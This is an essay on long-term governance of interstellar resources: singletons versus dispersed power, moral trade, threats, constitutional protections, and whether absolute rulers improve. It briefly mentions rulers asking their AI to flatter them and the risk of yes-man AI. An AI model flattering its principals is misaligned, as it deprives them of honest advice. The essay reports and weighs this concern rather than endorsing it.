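A rule could give each person an equal share or follow some other principle. Its results would depend on who wrote it, and a mistake in it could last as long as the stars. A and B would have little reason to accept equal shares unless they thought equal division was right or feared what C might do if they refused.

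Present law is a weak starting point for interstellar authority, because a treaty that can't settle claims to the Moon probably won't settle claims to the Andromeda galaxy. The Outer Space Treaty forbids countries to appropriate territory in space, but Common Wealth's *Star Wars* describes a dispute about whether the ban also covers private claims and extracted resources. Stanford Emerging Technology Review's *Space* (2025) reports serious concerns that the first nation to establish a permanent presence on the Moon could keep others out despite the treaty.

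Auctions and rules for allocating stars would need someone to enforce them at the destination. If a probe could reach another owner's star and defend it, the title to that star would be worthless, and stars would again go to whoever arrived first.

### Before the first launch

Enforcement is easiest before anyone leaves, when every possible launch site is in one solar system. Hanson calls the period in which coordination matters most the "crucial era", which starts when competitive interstellar colonization first becomes possible. While the economy near Earth is still growing or innovating quickly, later, better ships can overrun colonists who break the rules. As progress slows, the home system loses that advantage.

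Suppose a probe escapes and a faster one sets off after it ten years later.

| Speed of the escaped probe | Speed of the pursuer | Time until the pursuer catches up | Distance from home |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% of light speed | 90% | 11 years | 1 light-year |
| 90% | 99% | 110 years | 99 light-years |
| 99% | 99.9% | 1,110 years | 1,099 light-years |
| 99.9% | 99.9% | never | none |

The times are counted from the escape, as measured at home. The pursuer would catch an early, slow probe before it reached the nearest star, but a late, fast one could settle many stars before being caught, and each of those could launch more probes. This is why Forethought's essay warns against sending probes before nightwatchmen.

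The window might close soon after an intelligence explosion. MacAskill estimates that probes could reach every star system in the Milky Way, and every other galaxy within reach, using minutes or hours of the sun's output. One minute of that output is nearly 40 million times the energy humanity now uses in a year, so settling everything at once would take a huge industry in space, which rivals could easily see. But if there are 100 billion targets, each probe needs only about as much energy as the world now uses in a few hours to a few weeks, which a small group could eventually supply.

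A singleton could respond by banning interstellar travel. *The Coming Cosmic Control Conflict*, a post on Hanson's blog, predicts that a strong world government would be tempted to do this, since independent colonies could undo its controls on population, competition and changing values. One sustained escape could undo all its other successes, and each additional colony creates more chances for an escape. The singleton could lift the ban once it had claimed everything within reach. A singleton with values linear in resources would have strong reasons to claim them quickly, while one with satiable values might be content to guard the solar system.

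Delaying interstellar launches would be much harder in a multipolar world. 80,000 Hours' *Space governance* argues that long delays can require an infeasible amount of agreement between countries and companies, and that it's more promising to decide in advance how to allocate property and restrict weapons. Each power would fear that another was about to launch, and a power that couldn't launch might attack one that could. If several powers sent out their own probes and defences proved strong, civilization could stay divided permanently, because no power could unite the others by force, although they could still agree to merge.

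## What does a singleton do to the chances of a minority with correct values?

If a singleton claimed every reachable star, the people who controlled it would decide how to use them. That would be worrying if most people are wrong about what is good. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that most people may never adopt the right moral view, but that a minority who held it could still get much of what matters by trading with everyone else. The minority would need some power to trade with, and a singleton might leave them none.

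### Why most people may never agree

*No Easy Eutopia*, a companion essay, argues that very good futures are a narrow target. On its scale, extinction is worth 0 and the best future humanity could realistically reach is worth 1, so a future worth 0.5 is as good as a 50-50 gamble between the two. The value of the future may be the product of how well society handles many separate issues. *How hard to achieve is eutopia?* lists a dozen besides population size, including attitudes to digital minds and the nature of wellbeing. If the scores multiply, a society that scored 90% on each of ten issues would achieve only 35% of the possible value, and one that was perfect on nine but scored 3% on the tenth would achieve 3%.

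Today's moral agreement is mostly about things like health and wealth, which help with almost any goal. Moorhouse and MacAskill expect people to disagree more once technology lets them pursue their final goals directly. For example, someone who values only pleasure might fill a galaxy with blissful minds that want nothing, an outcome that could be nearly worthless to someone who values satisfied desires.

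Past moral progress is also weak evidence that a minority with correct values would prevail. Oppressed groups achieved much of that progress by campaigning for themselves, but chickens can't do this, and people could design digital servants that never complain.

Moorhouse and MacAskill are pessimistic whether or not there is an objective moral truth. If there is one, it may be so strange that people who learn it don't want to act on it. If there isn't, nothing draws people with different starting points towards the same view. Even two people who agreed that only pleasure matters would still have to agree on exactly which experiences are best.

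In that second case, correct values differ from speaker to speaker. Nearly everyone might then belong to a small minority that is right by their own standards, and would have a selfish reason to care how a singleton treats small minorities.

More wealth might make people more altruistic, because their selfish wants would be satisfied before their altruistic ones. But some people might selfishly want to own as many galaxies as possible. Billionaires give away only about $50 billion a year, while their wealth of about $16 trillion would earn $800 billion a year at a 5% return.

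### How a minority could trade

*Moral Trade* (Ord, 2015) gives the example of two friends. Victoria is a vegetarian who cares most about animals, and Paul cares most about global poverty. Victoria agrees to give 1% of her income to the poor if Paul stops eating meat. Each makes a small sacrifice, and both think the world is better for it. Opponents can also trade: if one person plans to give $1,000 to a gun-rights charity and another plans to give $1,000 to a gun-control charity, they might both prefer to send the whole $2,000 to Oxfam.

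The gains from trade could be far larger in space. Suppose most people want the Milky Way to be a pleasant place to live, while a minority wants as much flourishing as possible everywhere. About 20 billion galaxies are within reach, so the majority could have ours and the minority could have nearly all the rest. Moorhouse and MacAskill think such trade could work even if the minority is only one person in a million, or about 8,000 people today.

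Moral trade requires more trust than ordinary trade. Victoria has to know that Paul is keeping his promise to give up meat, and that he wouldn't have given it up anyway. Contracts and superintelligent inspectors could help with the first, but the second is harder to verify because it concerns what Paul would have done without the trade. Moral trade can also reward bad behaviour. Someone who cares nothing for animals might start eating meat so that others will pay him to stop.

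A trade also needs to be good only by the traders' own standards, so it could make the world worse according to the correct view. Ord thinks trade is unlikely to make the world worse overall, because people's moral views probably cluster near the truth. That is less reassuring if Moorhouse and MacAskill are right about how far apart views could be.

Will MacAskill still considers partial agreement followed by trade the most likely way to reach a near-best future. He once estimated that, if humanity survives, the expected value of the future is less than 1% of what it could be. He now guesses 5% to 10%, leaving aside the risk of suffering on an astronomical scale.

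### What concentration changes

If one person in 1,000 holds the correct view and chance alone decides who has power, a sole ruler has a 0.1% chance of being right. With 100 independent power-holders, the chance that at least one is right is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or 9.5%. That chance rises to 63% with 1,000 power-holders and 99.995% with 10,000.

However, the correct view's average share of power is 0.1% in every case. A sole ruler gives it all the power one time in 1,000 and none otherwise, while 10,000 equal power-holders almost always give it a share close to 0.1%. Concentrating power therefore only makes the outcome riskier. Whether the risk is worth taking depends on how much value the correct view gets from a share *s* of power. The table assumes that exactly ten of the 10,000 power-holders are right.

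| Value of a share *s* | Expected value with a sole ruler | Value with 10,000 power-holders | Which is better? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| √*s* | 0.1% | 3.2% | Spreading power, by about 32 times |
| *s* | 0.1% | 0.1% | Neither |
| *s*² | 0.1% | 0.0001% | Concentrating power, by 1,000 times |

Value would rise roughly with the square root of the minority's power if other people could give the minority much of what it wants while giving up little. A small amount of power would then achieve a lot, and each further increase would add less. Other people might not care about distant galaxies, for example, or they might agree to treat digital workers well for a small payment. It would also help if the same resources could serve both sides, as in a society that is both very happy and very wise.

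The value a minority achieves would be proportional to its share of resources if there were nothing useful to trade. This could happen if everyone had linear values and each group's best use of a galaxy was worthless to the others. Goldstein and Salib point out that markets can move resources to the people who value them most, whoever owned them first. But markets measure value by what people will pay, so a minority with 0.1% of the wealth couldn't buy many galaxies that richer groups also wanted.

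The square would fit a world where trade fails and a small share of power is nearly useless, perhaps because larger groups outvote the minority or because its projects only work on a huge scale. It could also fit if a little evil can spoil an otherwise good future. *No Easy Eutopia* considers views that count good and bad things separately and cap how much the good can add. On one such view, a civilization that filled all 10²² stars within reach could fail to be even half as good as possible because of what happened around a single star. If so, giving the correct view 99% of all power might not be enough.

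The first case seems the most likely if most people's wants can be satisfied, since they could then give a lot away without giving up much they want. But people could become so rich that only their linear wants remain unsatisfied. Moorhouse and MacAskill roughly guess that altruists will be ten times as common among people with linear values as in the whole population. If one person in 1,000 were an altruist, altruists might then get about 1% of whatever people with linear values compete for, and those with the correct view would get less.

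All these calculations depend on the number of people who hold power, not the number of states. A singleton whose citizens each own part of the universe could have 8 billion power-holders, while a multipolar world of ten dictators would have ten, with a 1% chance that any of them was right. The calculations also assume that the power-holders' values are independent. If 10,000 people seized power together but belonged to ten groups, and everyone within a group thought alike, the chance would again be 1%. Power-holders also aren't chosen at random, so the character of the people who seek power matters too.

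### How many power-holders are enough?

Forethought's *The value of moral diversity* has a model in which a few people with correct values, called "bodhisattvas", could achieve a great deal. Most other people are "easygoers", who care about the Milky Way but not about distant galaxies. A few are "rivals", who want the distant galaxies for incompatible purposes. If an auction divides those galaxies equally among *B* bodhisattvas and *R* rivals, the future achieves *B*/(*B* + *R*) of its possible value.

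Suppose one person in 10,000 is a bodhisattva and another one in 10,000 is a rival. Once there are enough power-holders to include some of both, the bodhisattvas get half of the distant galaxies on average. With fewer power-holders, their expected share is half the probability that at least one power-holder wants those galaxies. The last column of the table adds "destroyers", any one of whom would ruin everything, at one per million people.

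| Power-holders | Expected value | Expected value with destroyers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| 100 | 1% | 1% |
| 1,000 | 9% | 9% |
| 10,000 | 43% | 43% |
| 100,000 | 50% | 45% |
| 1,000,000 | 50% | 18% |

Spreading power from one person to 10,000 helps enormously, but spreading it further helps little and may do harm. If rivals were nine times as common as bodhisattvas, the expected value could not exceed 10%.

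Forethought considers several models together and estimates that between 10,000 and a million power-holders would give the best chance of a near-best future. The analysis leaves out fairness and the tendency of coups to select bad rulers, so Forethought guesses that the true number is higher. The inputs are also extremely uncertain. For example, bodhisattvas might be as common as one person in four or as rare as one in a million.

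The destroyers matter only if one person could ruin the universe before anyone else could react, which the author thinks is rather unlikely. A singleton could make this even less likely by controlling the most dangerous technology, while still dividing power among many citizens who decide how to use their own galaxies.

Having more power-holders could also improve their thinking. A dictator surrounded by flatterers and obliging AI might never hear a good argument against his own values. An equal could safely disagree with him, and might use AI to develop the best version of an unpopular view. Most of this benefit would probably come from the first 10 to 100 power-holders, provided they talked to one another.

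### Goods that everyone values a little

Moral trade can also work when nearly everyone has linear values. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) describes a hypothetical in which a million people each own a distant galaxy. Each can fill it with simulations of themselves or with something everyone values, such as flourishing civilizations. Each person values simulations of themselves 1,000 times as much as the shared good and doesn't value anyone else's simulations.

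If each person acts alone, they all choose simulations, and each gets a value of 1. If they all switch to the shared good, each gets 1,000,000 × 1/1,000 = 1,000. Everyone is 1,000 times better off by their own standards, even though they all care far more about themselves than about the shared good. The deal works because there are more than 1,000 of them. A sole ruler with the same values would fill all million galaxies with copies of himself.

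The deal is hard to reach voluntarily. If one owner kept their galaxy for simulations while everyone else switched, that owner would get 999,999/1,000 + 1, or almost 1,001. Each owner therefore does slightly better by cheating, whatever the others do.

One remedy is a contract that takes effect only if enough people sign. One stubborn or confused person can block a contract that requires everyone, but if it requires only 90%, each person may hope enough others will sign without them. In Forethought's model of 1,000 people who value the shared good 1% as much as their own, a 90% contract succeeds about a third of the time. With 100 million people who value it only 0.001% as much, it almost never succeeds, although each signer would pay $1 for $900 worth of benefit. Advanced technology could make cheating worse by letting people alter their own minds to stop caring about the shared good, and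 so avoid paying for it.

A government can solve this problem with taxes. Forethought therefore favours spreading power widely but keeping one government, or a fairly small number of governments, that can tax people to fund goods they vote for. By this argument, a democratic singleton would do better than either a dictator or a million independent star systems.

But concentrated power can sometimes produce more of the shared good. Suppose there are 1,000 units of resources, and each person wants one unit for themselves before spending anything on others. A sole ruler could spend 999 units on the shared good, while a hundred people could spend only 900. If people give a fixed fraction of their wealth to good causes, as many seem to now, neither coordination nor the number of owners makes any difference.

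A sole ruler might also fund the shared good if he accepted an unusual decision theory, under which he should treat his own choice as evidence of what similar minds elsewhere will choose. If the universe contains vast numbers of civilizations, a ruler who gives up some simulations of himself could then expect many distant strangers to make the same sacrifice, and he could gain much more by his own standards than he gave up. He would have this reason only if he also believed that the strangers' choices were correlated with his.

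The biggest question for a minority with correct values is whether the shared good is the right one. People might agree to spend their galaxies on harsh punishments for wrongdoers, which would be worse than spending them on simulations. They might also prefer a narrower deal, since someone who values their nation's glory 100 times as much as the good of everyone would rather coordinate with a billion compatriots than with all 10 billion people. Taxes could also hurt the minority by taking resources it would have used better.

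### Threats

A world with more independent powers also has more people who could make threats. Suppose Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't. Alice could threaten to mistreat vast numbers of them unless Bob gives her some of his resources. If he refuses and she carries out the threat, the animals suffer. If he gives in, she can spend the resources on things he considers worthless. People with correct values may be less willing to make such threats, so they could lose most of what they own even if nobody ever carries out a threat.

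Suppose people carry out threats with 1% of all resources and use the other 99% perfectly. If bad things count as much as good ones, the future is still worth 98% of the maximum (99 − 1). If bad things count 100 times as much, it is worth −1% (99 − 100), slightly worse than nothing. Representation could then do more harm than good if it came with even a few threats.

A sole ruler would have little need to threaten anyone. A singleton with many owners could outlaw threats, but a good law might be hard to write. Current laws against blackmail cover threats of violence, but Alice might open a cruel, legal farm and offer to close it for a price. A law that banned every such offer would also ban honest moral trades, like the one in which Victoria persuades Paul to stop eating meat. Moorhouse and MacAskill aren't sure that groups with different values could agree on a law that reliably stopped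 harmful threats.

### Majority bans

A democratic singleton could also prevent trade by banning what a minority values most. Most rich countries ban MDMA and psychedelics, although a minority of people value them highly and Forethought suggests they are arguably not very harmful to society. A future majority might similarly ban a new kind of mind because it found the idea disgusting, even if that mind would have the best experiences possible.

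Such a ban would be harder to escape under a singleton. If ten countries each independently had a 90% chance of banning something, there would be a 65% chance that at least one allowed it. With a single world government that was equally likely to ban it, the chance that it was allowed would be 10%.

A vote therefore doesn't guarantee any power. If the majority can decide how to use every galaxy, a group with 0.1% of the votes may get nothing, whereas 0.1% of the property would give it 20 million galaxies. Goldstein and Salib count individual rights and the separation of powers as parts of a liberal system, alongside majority rule. A singleton would need protections like these to make a minority's share of the votes worth having.

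Minorities can sometimes trade votes instead. Ord gives the example of a small party that holds the balance of power and supports several government bills in return for the one policy it cares about most. This works well when two large parties are evenly matched, but a party with 0.1% of the seats could rarely do it if one side had a secure majority.

### If everyone would eventually agree

The case for spreading power is much weaker if nearly everyone would adopt the correct view after enough reflection. Suppose 90% of people would, and value rises with the square root of the share of power they hold. Expected value would be 90% of the maximum under a sole ruler and about 95% with 10,000 power-holders. Spreading power would therefore raise expected value by about 5%, rather than 32-fold. If everyone would agree and act on their conclusions, even a dictatorship could be safe, as long as the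 dictator did the reflecting. MacAskill has been surprised by how many people believe something like this.

Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that most people would achieve very little by seeking power, even if they want it because they are sure that hardly anyone will ever agree with them. In their example, someone with a billionth of the world's power might multiply it by 100 in a lifetime, which would secure only about a millionth of the possible value. If many people would eventually agree, the same person could probably do more good by helping humanity survive or improving its institutions.

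They acknowledge that this reply doesn't work for someone who is already extremely powerful. So it might not persuade the leader of a project that could take over the world, who may be just as confident of having the correct values. But most such leaders would be wrong if correct values are rare, and *No Easy Eutopia* finds no reason to think that people with the right moral views are more likely to win a fight.

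## Would a singleton reserve resources for values it does not share?

A singleton that controls every reachable star doesn't need to bargain with anyone, but it might still give some stars to people whose values it doesn't share. It might have no use for most of the stars, care about the people who want them, or doubt its own values. A promise or a constitution might also bind it. If a minority with correct values has no power of its own, it can expect a share only for one of these reasons.

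### What giving would cost

A ruler that would be fully satisfied with 1% of all resources could give away the other 99% and lose nothing. If a ruler with values linear in resources made the same gift, it would lose 99% of the value it could have had.

Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* gives an example of moral trade in which people with common-sense values get the Milky Way and total utilitarians, who want as much wellbeing as possible, get all the other galaxies. A common-sense ruler could agree to this and lose almost nothing it values, because it would have little use for the other 20 billion galaxies. A total utilitarian ruler would have to give up only one galaxy in 20 billion, but the Milky Way has at least 100 billion stars, and the ruler would count every happy life they could have supported as a loss.

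A ruler with no use for distant galaxies might still leave them empty rather than give them away, especially if it feared that their new owners would become rivals. It needs some positive motive to give them away, though a very weak one could be enough. Suppose a ruler with about 20 billion galaxies gets ln(*x*) units of value from keeping *x* of them and *w* units from each one it gives to others. One more galaxy for itself is worth about 1/*x*, so it keeps galaxies until 1/*x* falls to *w*. If *w* is a thousandth, it keeps 1,000 galaxies and gives away the rest. If *w* is a billionth, it keeps a billion and still gives away 95%.

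A linear ruler, by contrast, would keep every galaxy even if it got 1 unit from each one it kept and 0.99 from each one it gave away.

Some rulers want little for themselves but care a lot about what others do. MacAskill mentions the Albigensian Crusade, in which Pope Innocent III set out to destroy Catharism, a dissenting Christian sect in southern France. About 200,000 Cathars died, and by 1350 the sect had disappeared from Europe. A ruler with similar aims might need only one planet for itself and still refuse to let heretics have a distant galaxy.

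Competitive wants are less of a problem. Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine people who want more galaxy-sized art installations than their rivals have. In a multipolar world, such a contest could use up any amount of resources, but a sole ruler would already have won it.

### Kindness and pluralism

A linear ruler might still give a little if its kindness were satiable. For example, it might want as many galaxies as possible but also want everyone now alive to have a good life, which might take only a few star systems. Seth Herd and cousin_it disagree about whether people could count on this in their LessWrong debate, *How risky would it be to make powerful AI obey one or a few people?* (2026). Herd points out that even 1% of a vastly larger economy would make people materially better off than ever. cousin_it doubts that they would get the 1%, since the early United States didn't need Native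 Americans and that didn't protect them. cousin_it adds that a ruler who wanted company could create new creatures it liked better.

Even a kind ruler might not give people what they value most. It might offer a minority long, comfortable lives but deny them a galaxy for a kind of mind the ruler considers pointless. It might also try to improve people against their will, as in one of cousin_it's examples, where a well-meaning ruler forces gay people into conversion therapy.

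Respect for pluralism would help more, because the ruler would let people use their share as they thought best. But a pluralist ruler would still have to decide which views deserve a share. If it counted only views people already hold, it would miss a correct view that nobody has thought of yet. It would also have to decide what to forbid, since a group might want a galaxy to torture minds there, and like a democratic majority, it might forbid too much.

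### Doubt about its own values

Moral uncertainty can motivate only a ruler that wants to do what is right, whatever that turns out to be. Moorhouse and MacAskill contrast this desire with wanting a particular thing and happening to think it right. They suspect that most people today are closer to the second case. People like certain things, including their own power, and want more of them.

Suppose a ruler does want to do what is right. It is 90% confident in its own linear view and gives a rival linear view 10% credence. By each view's standards, using all resources as it recommends is worth 1 and the other view's use of them is worth nothing. If the rival view gets a share *s*, the expected value is

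0.9(1 − *s*) + 0.1*s* = 0.9 − 0.8*s*.

Suppose a ruler has 90% credence in its own moral view and 10% in a rival view, and reserves a share *s* of its galaxies for the rival view. If each view values only the galaxies used its way, and the ruler treats those values as equal, the expected value is 0.9(1 − *s*) + 0.1*s*. This is highest when *s* is zero, so a ruler who maximises expected value gives the rival view nothing, and would do the same if its credence in that view were 49%. But if the ruler thinks galaxies used the rival's way would be worth ten times as much if the rival view is right, the expected value is 0.9(1 − *s*) + *s*, or 0.9 + 0.1*s*, and the rival view gets everything. The answer therefore depends on how the ruler compares value across moral views, and philosophers have not agreed on how to do that.

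Other rules are less extreme. The ruler could divide resources in proportion to its credence in each view. It could also imagine a delegate for each view and look for a fair bargain between them. One way to do this is to choose the division that maximises

*V*^0.9 × *W*^0.1,

where *V* and *W* are the values achieved by the standards of the ruler's view and the rival view. The table gives the share that a rival view with 10% credence would receive under each rule. In the last column, a millionth of all resources would satisfy the rival view completely.

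| Rule | Linear rival view | Satiable rival view |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Follow the most credible view | 0 | 0 |
| Maximise expected value | 0 | a millionth |
| Divide by credence | 10% | 10% |
| Bargain between delegates | 10% | a millionth |

When the rival view is linear, the choice of rule matters as much as the amount of doubt. A satiable view does well under three of the four rules, because a millionth of the resources is enough to satisfy it. A ruler who maximises expected value would give it that millionth even if their credence in it were only two in a million.

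None of these rules helps a view that the ruler is certain is false. MacAskill expects that people will eventually be able to edit their own beliefs, so a religious zealot could choose to become unshakeably certain. A ruler who did this would no longer have any doubt that could lead them to reserve resources for other views.

An uncertain ruler could also wait. In the example, following its own view now has an expected value of 0.9, while first finding out which view is right would raise that to 1. A few thousand years of study would lose very little, because many stars will shine for billions of years. A ruler might therefore leave most galaxies untouched while it investigated.

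But a singleton might not investigate very hard whether its values are wrong. Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that politicians choose advisers who broadly share their worldview, then ask how to carry it out rather than whether it is wrong. Even an open-minded ruler could find the right answer incomprehensible, which Moorhouse and MacAskill compare to explaining the importance of online privacy to a Sumerian priest in 2500 BC. The ruler might also be unconvinced, after an afternoon's thought, by an argument they would accept after a million years of reflection.

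### Promises made before taking power

A contender for sole power might promise to share the universe in return for support. Suppose it has linear values and a 50% chance of winning, and that promising 5% of all galaxies to a minority would raise that chance to 55%. Its expected share would rise from 50% to 0.55 × 95%, or about 52%, so even a completely selfish contender would gain by making the promise. But once it has won, it can keep the promised 5% by breaking its word, and nobody can punish it.

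Some rulers would keep the promise because they valued honesty. A minority that didn't want to rely on a ruler's honesty could ask the contender to build the promise into its military AI before the takeover. The minority would have to ask while the contender still needed its support.

Timing also affects how much a contender can offer. Moorhouse and MacAskill note that in a bargain today, many people could get most of what they want from ordinary goods. Once they are very rich, their remaining wants may be linear and much harder to satisfy. A contender who bargains now could therefore win most people's support with ordinary goods and still have many galaxies to promise to a minority with linear values.

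In Forethought's *AGI and World Government*, MacAskill and Hadshar suggest that countries should govern a joint AGI project under a temporary agreement and renegotiate it after a fixed number of years, as members of the satellite organisation Intelsat did. This is sensible because people will probably design a better world government after more thought and with AI's help. But a group whose support was essential to the first agreement might have nothing to offer by the second, and so could lose its share of resources. The first agreement could protect the group by setting a minimum share that later agreements must respect.

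### Constitutional protection

A constitution could reserve a share of resources for minorities, but the clause would be only as secure as the rules for amending it. If the governing board of an AGI project could delete the clause by a simple vote, the minority would still depend on the board's goodwill. AI enforcers could refuse to recognise such an amendment if their makers had built them to obey the original clause.

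Requiring a popular vote might not be much safer. MacAskill and Hadshar cite a survey of 24 countries in which 64% of people thought rule by a strong leader or the military would be a good way to govern their country. The figure was 31% in the countries most likely to join a multilateral AGI project. Someone who approves of a strong leader might still support minority rights, but these numbers aren't evidence that most voters would insist on limits to a ruler's power.

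The wording would matter too. MacAskill uses the US Constitution as an example of founders making their values last, since its liberal ideas have survived in recognisable form for more than two centuries. But the original text also protected slavery. A clause that reserved galaxies for a list of named religions and philosophies could easily leave out the correct one. Giving each person a share of the galaxies instead would let people change their minds, but it would do nothing for animals, or for digital minds that the law didn't count as people.

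### Would absolute power improve a ruler?

Whether a ruler is kind, keeps promises or admits doubt depends partly on its character. MacAskill argues that the people most likely to become global dictators are more likely than average to have "dark tetrad" traits: sadism, narcissism, psychopathy (which includes a lack of remorse) and Machiavellianism (a tendency to manipulate others). Such a ruler might torture enemies for entertainment. A dictator would also never need to listen to critics, and moral progress often depends on having to answer them.

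Herd is guardedly optimistic. He thinks most people wish others more good than harm, and that competition for power brings out the worst in them. He expects a ruler with completely secure power and a truthful superintelligent adviser to become a better person over time, because such a ruler would have nothing to fear and could learn almost anything by asking. He puts the risk of a truly horrible outcome at 1% to 10% for the people most likely to gain control, and he would rather nobody built such AI until people understood it better. He prefers one ruler mainly because he thinks giving everyone an AI that could invent new weapons would be even more dangerous.

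MacAskill offers little evidence about dictators' personalities, and his bibliography lists only two short articles on the subject. *The peculiar personality of strongmen* (2020) gives him some support. It used ratings from more than 1,800 scholars to compare 157 candidates in 81 elections, including 14 with autocratic tendencies, such as Putin, Erdoğan and Orbán. The 14 scored significantly higher on narcissism, psychopathy and Machiavellianism, even compared with other right-wing candidates. But only about six experts rated each candidate, and they already knew how these leaders had behaved. The study didn't measure sadism, the most frightening trait in an absolute ruler. The candidates also had to win elections, whereas someone might gain control of a superintelligence by running a company or a government laboratory.

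Several studies support Herd's claim that fear makes leaders worse. *Fear of losing power corrupts those who wield it* (Wisse, Rus and colleagues, 2019) found that leaders who feared losing power behaved more selfishly, especially in competitive organisations. *Fear is the path to the dark side* links the same fear to abuse of subordinates, based on an experiment with 365 leaders and a field study of 546.

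*The essential tension between leadership and power* (Maner and Mead, 2010) reports five experiments in which leaders mostly served their groups. But leaders who strongly wanted dominance withheld information from the group and excluded a highly skilled member when their own position was insecure. They stopped when their group was competing against another one. A singleton's position would be secure, but it would have no outside rival.

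Other experiments suggest that power itself can corrupt. In *Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone*, Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues appointed some participants as leaders and let them decide how much money they and their followers received. Leaders could take extra, but every 5 units they gained cost their followers 6. Leaders with more followers or more options to choose from were more likely to abuse their position. Honest people took less at first, but honesty didn't protect them from the effect of power. The University of Melbourne's *Power corrupts because it inflates narcissism* describes an experiment with 206 people, half of whom were told they would be the "boss" of a group task. As the title suggests, the researchers think being in charge can change people's character for the worse.

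Herd could reply that Bendahan's leaders made money by taking from others, but a ruler who owns everything has almost nothing to gain. In Bendahan and colleagues' model, a leader breaks a social norm when the gain exceeds the discomfort of breaking it, and power reduces the discomfort. Suppose an ordinary leader would gain 10 units by robbing a minority but feel 12 units of discomfort. He would not rob them. If absolute power lowered the gain to 1 and the discomfort to 3, he still would not, but if the discomfort fell to 0.5, he would. For a ruler with linear values, the gain might stay at 10, in which case even a discomfort of 3 would not stop him. Herd's reply is therefore much stronger for satiable rulers than for linear ones.

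Power may also affect different people differently. *Out of Control!?* describes research suggesting that power amplifies the dispositions people already have. *Cheating at the Top* finds that a dominant personality explains dishonesty more consistently than having power does. If so, who becomes the ruler matters most, and a contest that rewards ruthlessness is a bad way to choose one.

The historical evidence is hard to interpret. cousin_it points out that King Leopold II of Belgium treated the Belgians well and the Congolese, over whom he had more power, horribly. But Leopold profited from Congolese labour, which a ruler with unlimited robots wouldn't need. A commenter on Herd's longer essay, *Extreme concentration of power over ASI has non-obvious advantages*, wasn't reassured, arguing that many cruel people will do great harm for a tiny gain or a little pleasure. Herd answered that even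 among powerful people, most have more empathy than sadism, which he thinks is enough for a good future on average.

The ruler in Herd's scenario also has to want the truth. According to cousin_it, rulers have always wanted yes-men and will now want a yes-man AI. Herd concedes that leaders tend to collect flatterers and might tell their AI to flatter them too, though he hopes an objective AI would partly make up for this.

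Unlimited time would not guarantee moral improvement either. One commenter argued that moral progress often comes from discomfort, which a ruler could always avoid, and asked whether a three-year-old whose every wish came true would grow up well. The commenter also noted that a ruler might alter its own mind in some strange way before it asked for help in becoming better. Suppose that each year the ruler has a 2% chance of starting to improve morally and a 3% chance of making a change that permanently prevents this. Its chance of ever improving is then about 40%, however long it lives.

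Herd is probably right that secure rulers would behave better than frightened ones, other things being equal. The claim that they would keep improving for centuries is much more speculative, because the experiments tested people who still lived under laws and among equals, and nobody has studied a person who has neither laws nor equals.

Even the future Herd hopes for might disappoint a minority with unusual values. He expects most rulers to end up with something like libertarian utilitarianism, while keeping a lot of resources for their own projects. He accepts that a future where most people get what they want could still be a tragedy compared with the best possible future.

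### Is a small share enough?

Suppose a ruler reserves 1% of the 20 billion reachable galaxies and divides them equally among 1,000 minority views, so that each view gets 200,000 galaxies. If one galaxy would satisfy the correct values, this is far more than enough. Moorhouse and MacAskill think we should aim to give easily satisfied views a small share of the universe, because this could achieve a near-best future by the standards of many views while using very few resources.

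If the correct values are linear, the same 200,000 galaxies yield only 0.001% of the possible value, unless the ruler's own galaxies also contain something valuable. A 1% chance of persuading the ruler to adopt the correct view would be worth 1,000 times as much. A minority with linear values should therefore care more about whether the ruler is open to persuasion than about a small grant.

A grant of resources may not satisfy even satiable values if those values concern what happens everywhere. A minority that wants no mind to suffer gains little from a peaceful galaxy of its own if the ruler fills the others with miserable servants. The minority needs the ruler to accept a ban on such suffering. A linear ruler could lose much more from a ban than from a grant. If the ban made its economy 5% less productive, the ruler would lose five times as much as it would by giving away 1% of its resources.

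### Could the ruler take it back?

A share that the ruler can revoke at will may be worth very little. Suppose there is a 0.01% chance each century that the ruler takes the minority's galaxies back. The minority then keeps them for a million years on average. A star like the sun shines for about 10 billion years, so the minority would use only about 0.01% of its lifetime output. Someone who wanted good lives for the people now alive might be content with a million years, but someone with linear values would lose almost all of the share's potential value.

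The minority would be much safer if it could defend its own galaxies. If defence is as strong between galaxies as it seems to be, even a far richer ruler couldn't retake them. But the ruler would have to give up control over them, including the power to stop the minority from building a weapon that could destroy everything. The ruler might insist on keeping enforcers in each galaxy, and the minority would have to trust that the ruler would never order them to evict it.

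The expansion of the universe could also help make a gift permanent, because it will put the furthest galaxies out of the ruler's reach first. The ruler could start by giving these away, as long as it left no enforcers there. The minority would have to send its probes early, before the expansion put the galaxies out of its own reach.

If people learn to edit their own preferences, a ruler could also bind itself by adopting a permanent wish to honour the grant. But Herd thinks someone with secure power would be unlikely to commit to a fixed path, because that would mean giving up freedom. He offers this as a reason for hope, since a ruler who keeps an open mind can correct its mistakes. The same ruler could also decide 10,000 years later that the grant was a mistake.
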